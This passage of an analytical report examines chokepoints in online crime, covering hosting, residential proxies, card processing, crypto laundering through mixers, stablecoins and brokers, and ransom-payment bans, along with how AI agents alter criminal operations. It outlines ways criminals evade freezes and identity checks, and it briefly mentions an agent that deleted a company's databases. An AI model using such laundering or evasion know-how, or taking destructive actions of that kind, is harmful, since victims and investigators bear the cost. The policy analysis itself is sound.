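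Software that repeats a procedure tends to leave the same traces each time. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning, recognised Stark's traffic on the WorkTitans network partly because the scanning patterns had not changed. A shared icon made ARTEX consoles identifiable. An operator can remove traces like these, but only once he knows about them.

Residential proxies help agents hide this repetition. The automated sign-up attempts at the AI video company came from so few addresses that a short list could have blocked nearly all of them. If the operator had spread them across 105,000 homes, each attempt would have appeared to come from a different household. The company would have had to look for other similarities, such as identical browser settings or payment details.

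Blocking addresses is also risky when criminals share them with innocent people. A company that blocks a home network address may lock out the family that uses it, and few companies can realistically block a major cloud provider. Criminals who work from a victim's cloud account or a hacked website don't need a host willing to accept them.

### Which suppliers are hard to replace?

| Supplier | How concentrated | How long a block has lasted |
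|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting companies | Hardly at all; MaxiDed's merchants used 394 | Until the customer rents another server |
| Bulletproof hosts with their own networks | Somewhat, but they can change names | Aeza began moving within three weeks; Stark had no lasting interruption |
| Companies connecting a host to the internet | Often only one or two per host | Four months before spam recovered from McColo's disconnection |
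| Domain registries | One for each ending, but hundreds of endings | Usually a day or two for booters that returned; their traffic took longer |
| Operators of home-connection networks | A few large ones behind many brands | Unknown; IPIDEA reportedly kept more than half its devices |

Losing an ordinary host or domain name no longer delays a well-prepared operation for more than a few days. The companies that connect a rogue host to the internet can still cause a longer delay by disconnecting it, but only if criminals keep something there that they can't easily move. When McColo's providers disconnected it, its customers lost contact with the computers they had infected. An agent-run crew with a backup and no botnet would lose only a server.

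Disrupting large proxy operators is the more promising way to hinder agent-run crime, because many unrelated crews' agents may depend on the same few networks. Proxy networks also depend on app stores to reach new devices. Google's Play Protect can disable known proxy apps on certified Android devices, which makes those devices harder to recruit again. It doesn't protect LG or Samsung televisions, so those manufacturers would have to remove the proxy code from their own stores.

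## Is getting paid the part that agents cannot copy?

An agent can open a hosting account or switch to another proxy within minutes, but a criminal who wants money needs a victim or customer to send it, and usually a bank or broker to turn it into something he can spend. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) argues that getting paid is the hardest part of online crime to scale up, because ways of collecting money are scarce, slow to expand and subject to identity checks.

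### The banks behind spam

Much of the evidence comes from email spam. Levchenko and colleagues (2011) tried 120 times to buy remedies, software and imitation luxury goods from websites advertised in spam. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, and the card records showed which bank had collected the money. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which they had records. After adjusting for the amount of spam each seller sent, they estimated that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods.

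One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but sellers could buy new ones elsewhere, some for under $1. Replacing a bank was harder because a shop needs a merchant account to take cards, and getting one directly from a bank took days or weeks. The researchers found no middleman who offered one in less than five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, only one new bank appeared.

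Levchenko and colleagues did not close any accounts, so they could only estimate the effect of losing those banks. In a 2012 study, McCoy and colleagues measured what happened when owners of copied brands reported some merchant accounts to the card networks. The researchers placed orders with 40 businesses that supplied goods and took payments for spammers' websites. Most of the reported accounts disappeared within 30 days. The table shows how the researchers' next order went after an account dropped out of use.

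| Result of the next order | 48 accounts with a complaint | 185 accounts without one |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| The seller used a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but overall they barely increased the share who could no longer take cards. Among sellers of pirated software, no later order succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 accounts that drew no complaint, but complaints made no visible difference among online pharmacies. A large software company had pursued every new account the software sellers opened, whereas complaints against pharmacies were patchier. The numbers are small, but persistence seems to have mattered more than the first closure.

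Changing banks was also expensive. Banks hold back part of a risky shop's takings to cover refunds, and a seller who lost his account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some pharmacies began asking customers for photo ID to keep investigators out, and one man who referred customers to them complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Other pharmacies told the bank they were selling groceries or cosmetics.

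Criminals eventually found specialists to solve the problem. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes firms that offered card processing to counterfeit shops as brand owners increased the pressure. Like bulletproof hosts, these firms made money by serving customers who faced takedowns.

### PayPal and the booters

Researchers tried the same approach in 2014 on attack-for-hire websites, known as booters. According to *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), they reported the accounts of 23 booters to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, so the owners could no longer withdraw the money in the accounts. The owners opened new accounts, but these lasted about three days on average, compared with nearly eight before. The share of booters able to accept PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to a low of about 10%, and seven booters closed.

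Krebs on Security (2015) describes the 10% as the share of booters still active. That overstates the damage, because the researchers counted a booter as active only if it could take PayPal. Most of the others kept operating and took alternatives such as Bitcoin.

Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, seem to have lost many customers by taking only Bitcoin. Lizard Stresser, which did so, turned 2% of its registered users into paying customers, while two booters that took PayPal managed 15% and 23%. But Lizard Stresser's owners were famous for knocking Xbox and PlayStation services offline at Christmas 2014, so the site may have attracted more people who were just curious.

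Records from one booter, vDOS, are more convincing. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, used its leaked database to show that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. vDOS's revenue fell from over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in its last full month, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The effect lasted longer than that of any domain seizure on attacks, but vDOS stayed in business until someone hacked it and police arrested the people running it. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, puts its earnings over two years at more than $597,000.

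A teenager may not bother to buy bitcoin for a $20 subscription, but a company whose files a gang has encrypted can hire a specialist to buy it. Ransomware groups therefore have little trouble accepting payment, but they have difficulty spending the money afterwards.

### How a ransom becomes spendable money

A ransom typically passes through several stages, though a criminal may skip some or repeat them.

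| Stage | What the criminal does | Who can stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Receives bitcoin at an address he created without giving a name | Nobody, unless police get his private key |
| Mixing or bridging | Blends his coins with other people's, or moves their value to a different blockchain | Police, if they can seize the service's servers |
| Dollar-linked token | Swaps into a token such as USDT, whose price stays close to one dollar | The issuer, which can freeze tokens at any address |
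| Broker or exchange | Sells the tokens for ordinary money | The broker or exchange, if it checks customers and where their coins came from |
| Bank account, card or cash | Receives the money, often through a mule, who lets criminals use his account | The bank or card company |

Criminals laundering cryptocurrency choose between secrecy and speed. Europol reports that one mixing method, which combines many users' coins in a single transaction, can take an hour per round. Those in a hurry use bridges and automated exchanges, which are blockchain programs that swap one currency for another without checking users' identities.

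Dollar-linked tokens, or stablecoins, protect criminals from swings in the price of bitcoin, but they give the company that issues them power over the money. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze the tokens held at an address.

Identity checks apply mainly at the broker and the bank. Criminals can get around them by using an exchange in a country with weak rules, a prepaid card that draws on cryptocurrency, or a desk that hands over cash. Europol warns that minors rent out their wallets, sometimes without realising that they are laundering money.

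Each helper takes a cut. Suppose a gang receives $1 million and pays 3% for mixing, 1% for swapping, 5% to a broker and 10% to mules. It keeps

$1,000,000 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 = about $821,000

If police shut down the broker and the next one charges 20%, the gang keeps about $691,000, or 16% less. Disrupting cash-outs can therefore make crime less profitable without stopping it. To stop it, police would have to remove enough brokers that the gang couldn't find another at a price it would accept.

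### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. It had helped ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals launder more than $100 million since 2019, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*.

On 6 March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency, the law firm Willkie (2025) reports. Indian police arrested a Garantex executive soon afterwards. Garantex then moved its customers and their funds to a successor, Grinex.

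Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions* reports that Grinex let customers recover the funds authorities had frozen by using A7A5, a rouble-linked token issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan. By August 2025, when the United States sanctioned it too, Grinex had processed billions of dollars in transactions. Garantex lost its name and at least $26 million in the seizure, but the business was large again in less than six months.

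A theft hurt Grinex more than sanctions had. *Kyrgyzstan-based crypto exchange Grinex shuts down after $13.7M cyber heist* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the exchange suspended operations in April 2026 after a theft of about $13.7 million, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies. ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reports that Chainalysis doubted this because the thieves did not move the money the way state hackers usually do. The loss was only about half of what the authorities had frozen at Garantex. Perhaps nobody offered to reimburse customers this time, or the owners had other reasons to close.

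The thieves also showed how to escape a token freeze. Roy's *Sanctioned crypto exchange Grinex suspends trading after $14M hack* describes how they took USDT from 54 wallets and quickly converted it so that Tether couldn't freeze it. A freeze works best against someone who keeps a large balance in one place, as Garantex did. Tether and its partners said they had frozen more than $300 million in criminal funds in the year or so to October 2025, but that total doesn't show how much crime the freezes prevented.

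The people behind A7A5 have less reason to cooperate with Western police. The token belongs to A7, a payment network that a Russian bank and the fugitive Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor created in late 2024. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that A7 sends money through companies in other countries, which use false trade documents to disguise the payments. More than $17 billion passed through these companies from January 2025 to June 2026, or about $11 billion a year. This yearly figure is over ten times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced in 2024.

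The US Treasury says cybercriminals use A7, but they are clearly not its main business. A7 exists to get round sanctions on a whole country, so it can easily handle a few ransom payments, and losing its criminal customers wouldn't bankrupt it. In October 2026 the Treasury designated A7 as a transnational criminal organisation and proposed banning some transfers that involve its partner companies, but it is too early to measure the effect.

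### Huione and the Prince Group

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, offered payment services and owned a marketplace on Telegram where money launderers advertised to scammers. In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime office said that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. In October the office finalized a rule that forbids American banks to hold accounts for Huione or to let its payments through the accounts they hold for foreign banks. Almost any foreign bank that deals in dollars needs an account of this kind, so the rule also discourages banks outside the United States from serving Huione.

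Telegram removed the marketplace's channels that May. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic found that traders moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a 30% stake. Huione had also launched its own dollar-linked token, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. The American rule can't stop a launderer from trading one token for another on Telegram, but he will need a bank or a cash dealer to get dollars.

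The largest seizure came on 14 October 2025. US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. They also asked a court to order the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, which they already controlled. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. US prosecutors did not explain how they had obtained the private keys, so it is unclear whether they could seize another group's bitcoin in the same way.

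These bitcoin, like the money seized from Qakbot's alleged leader, were largely savings. Taking savings can punish an owner and compensate his victims, but a scam compound pays its bills with money from new victims. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the Prince Group's alleged scam income other groups took over.

### Identity checks at a payment processor

Better evidence on identity checks comes from Cryptomus, a Canadian-registered company that processed cryptocurrency payments for websites. Its volume collapsed after it started asking customers to identify themselves, according to Krebs on Security's *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering* (2026), which cites research by TRM Labs. Evidently many customers had been using Cryptomus because it didn't check their identities.

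The checks were not a lasting barrier. Canada fined Cryptomus a record 176 million Canadian dollars in October 2025, and the company responded by launching Heleket, a parallel service without checks. In one month late that year, more than 900 illicit services or users dealt with Cryptomus and Heleket. Chainalysis found that the two together received more criminal money than all the mixers it tracks.

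Britain sanctioned Cryptomus on 8 October 2026. According to a message from its automated support account that day, the company couldn't process transactions. Richard Sanders, an investigator who had spent months mapping its payments, wrote that fines don't stop such a business but sanctions "kill the operation." Garantex, however, survived nearly three years of American sanctions.

Mixers have been easier to close. In November 2025 Swiss and German police seized Cryptomixer's servers and more than €25 million in cryptocurrency, Europol reports. Customers had put over €1.3 billion through it since 2016, so the seizure equaled about 2% of that. A mixer holds each customer's coins only briefly, which limits how much any raid can recover.

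Large crypto exchanges have been cutting off Russian customers. In October 2026 KuCoin became the third major platform that month to restrict them, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). This should push Russian criminals towards local brokers or accounts in other people's names. If brokers raise their fees as a result, the restrictions will have made it more expensive for criminals to get paid, but there are no public figures on whether fees have risen.

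### Should governments ban ransom payments?

Governments could also try to stop victims from paying. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require other companies to notify it before paying. North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public agencies to pay.

A victim who pays a ransom helps himself but funds attacks on other people. If criminals expect a ban on ransom payments to be enforced, they have less reason to attack anyone it covers. The chief objection is that a hospital without working backups may be unable to restore its systems quickly without paying, so patients could suffer for the sake of deterring future attacks. Lawmakers could exempt emergencies, but that would give gangs a reason to cause them.

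A ban that covers only public bodies may also shift attacks to private companies, since criminals with access to many networks could choose the victims still allowed to pay. Extending the ban to everyone would close that gap but might lead companies to pay secretly. Those companies would be less likely to ask the police for help, and the gang could demand more money by threatening to expose the payment.

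Cheap attacks make the problem harder. A criminal breaks even when

Share of victims who pay = cost per attack ÷ average payment

Suppose a payment averages about $60,000, close to the 2025 median in Chainalysis' data. If each attack costs a human crew $5,000, the crew breaks even when one victim in 12 pays. In the campaign against online retailers, each breach cost roughly $97. At that price, an attacker would need only about one victim in 600 to pay. Extortion costs more than a break-in, because someone has to negotiate with the victim and launder the money, but a ban that ruins a human crew might still leave an automated one profitable.

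### What agents change

An agent can create thousands of wallets in seconds, because each is only a secret number and an address calculated from it. It can split a ransom among them and keep moving the pieces across several blockchains without a break. This helps an operator move the money before anyone freezes it. But most blockchains keep a permanent public record, so investigators can still use software to trace the money months later.

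Companies are also building ways for agents to pay for things. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase released x402, which lets a program buy a service without opening an account. The program requests the service, receives a price and a payment address, and then repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a dollar-linked token. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, uses a signed record to show that a person authorised the purchase. A criminal's agent would find it harder to buy from a seller who insisted on such a record and on knowing who had signed it.

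These systems could let a criminal pay for servers and models without cashing out. At $25 a company, $100,000 in tokens would fund attacks on 4,000 companies. Closing his route to a bank would remove his reason to continue, but he could still pay for attacks and might keep going for months in the hope of finding another broker. Freezing his tokens would hurt him sooner if he kept them in one place.

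Synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details, could reduce the need for mules. Europol says fraudsters already exploit online banks that sign up customers quickly. Suppose an agent applies for accounts under false names, one application in 20 succeeds, and each account can receive $2,000 before the bank investigates. Moving $1 million would take 500 accounts and 10,000 applications. An agent could fill in that many forms, but banks would have 10,000 chances to notice a repeated device, photograph or wording.

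The accounts also have to send the money on to someone. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* suggests using these transfers to detect fraud, because accounts that look unrelated often lead to the same few cash-out points. A bank that found one such point could trace the accounts that pay into it, however many names the agent had invented.

An agent can't create the ordinary money a broker pays out. If agents allowed gangs to steal twice as much, the gangs would need brokers with twice as much cash, or would have to wait longer and pay higher fees. Ransomware crews may not reach this limit soon, because a network such as A7 handles far more money than they take. A small operator without contacts would reach it first, and might have to trust a stranger with the money.

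### Crimes that need no payment

Payment controls have little effect on attackers who don't want money. The volunteers who flood websites for NoName057(16) act mainly from political conviction, and the activist who broke into organisations linked to European politics used stolen model access to run his campaign. Spies want information, and their governments fund them. Freezing tokens might make a server or a proxy harder for these attackers to buy, but it wouldn't remove their motive.

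An attack can also do damage when the extortion fails. JADEPUFFER's agent deleted a company's databases and left a payment address that may have belonged to a stranger. If agents make attacks so cheap that careless operators launch many, more victims could lose their data without any criminal profiting.

States that hire criminals are a partial exception. Europol says governments increasingly use criminal networks for sabotage, and describes these governments as simply another customer. But the people they hire still expect a fee, and may want to spend it in a country where banks check the source of money.
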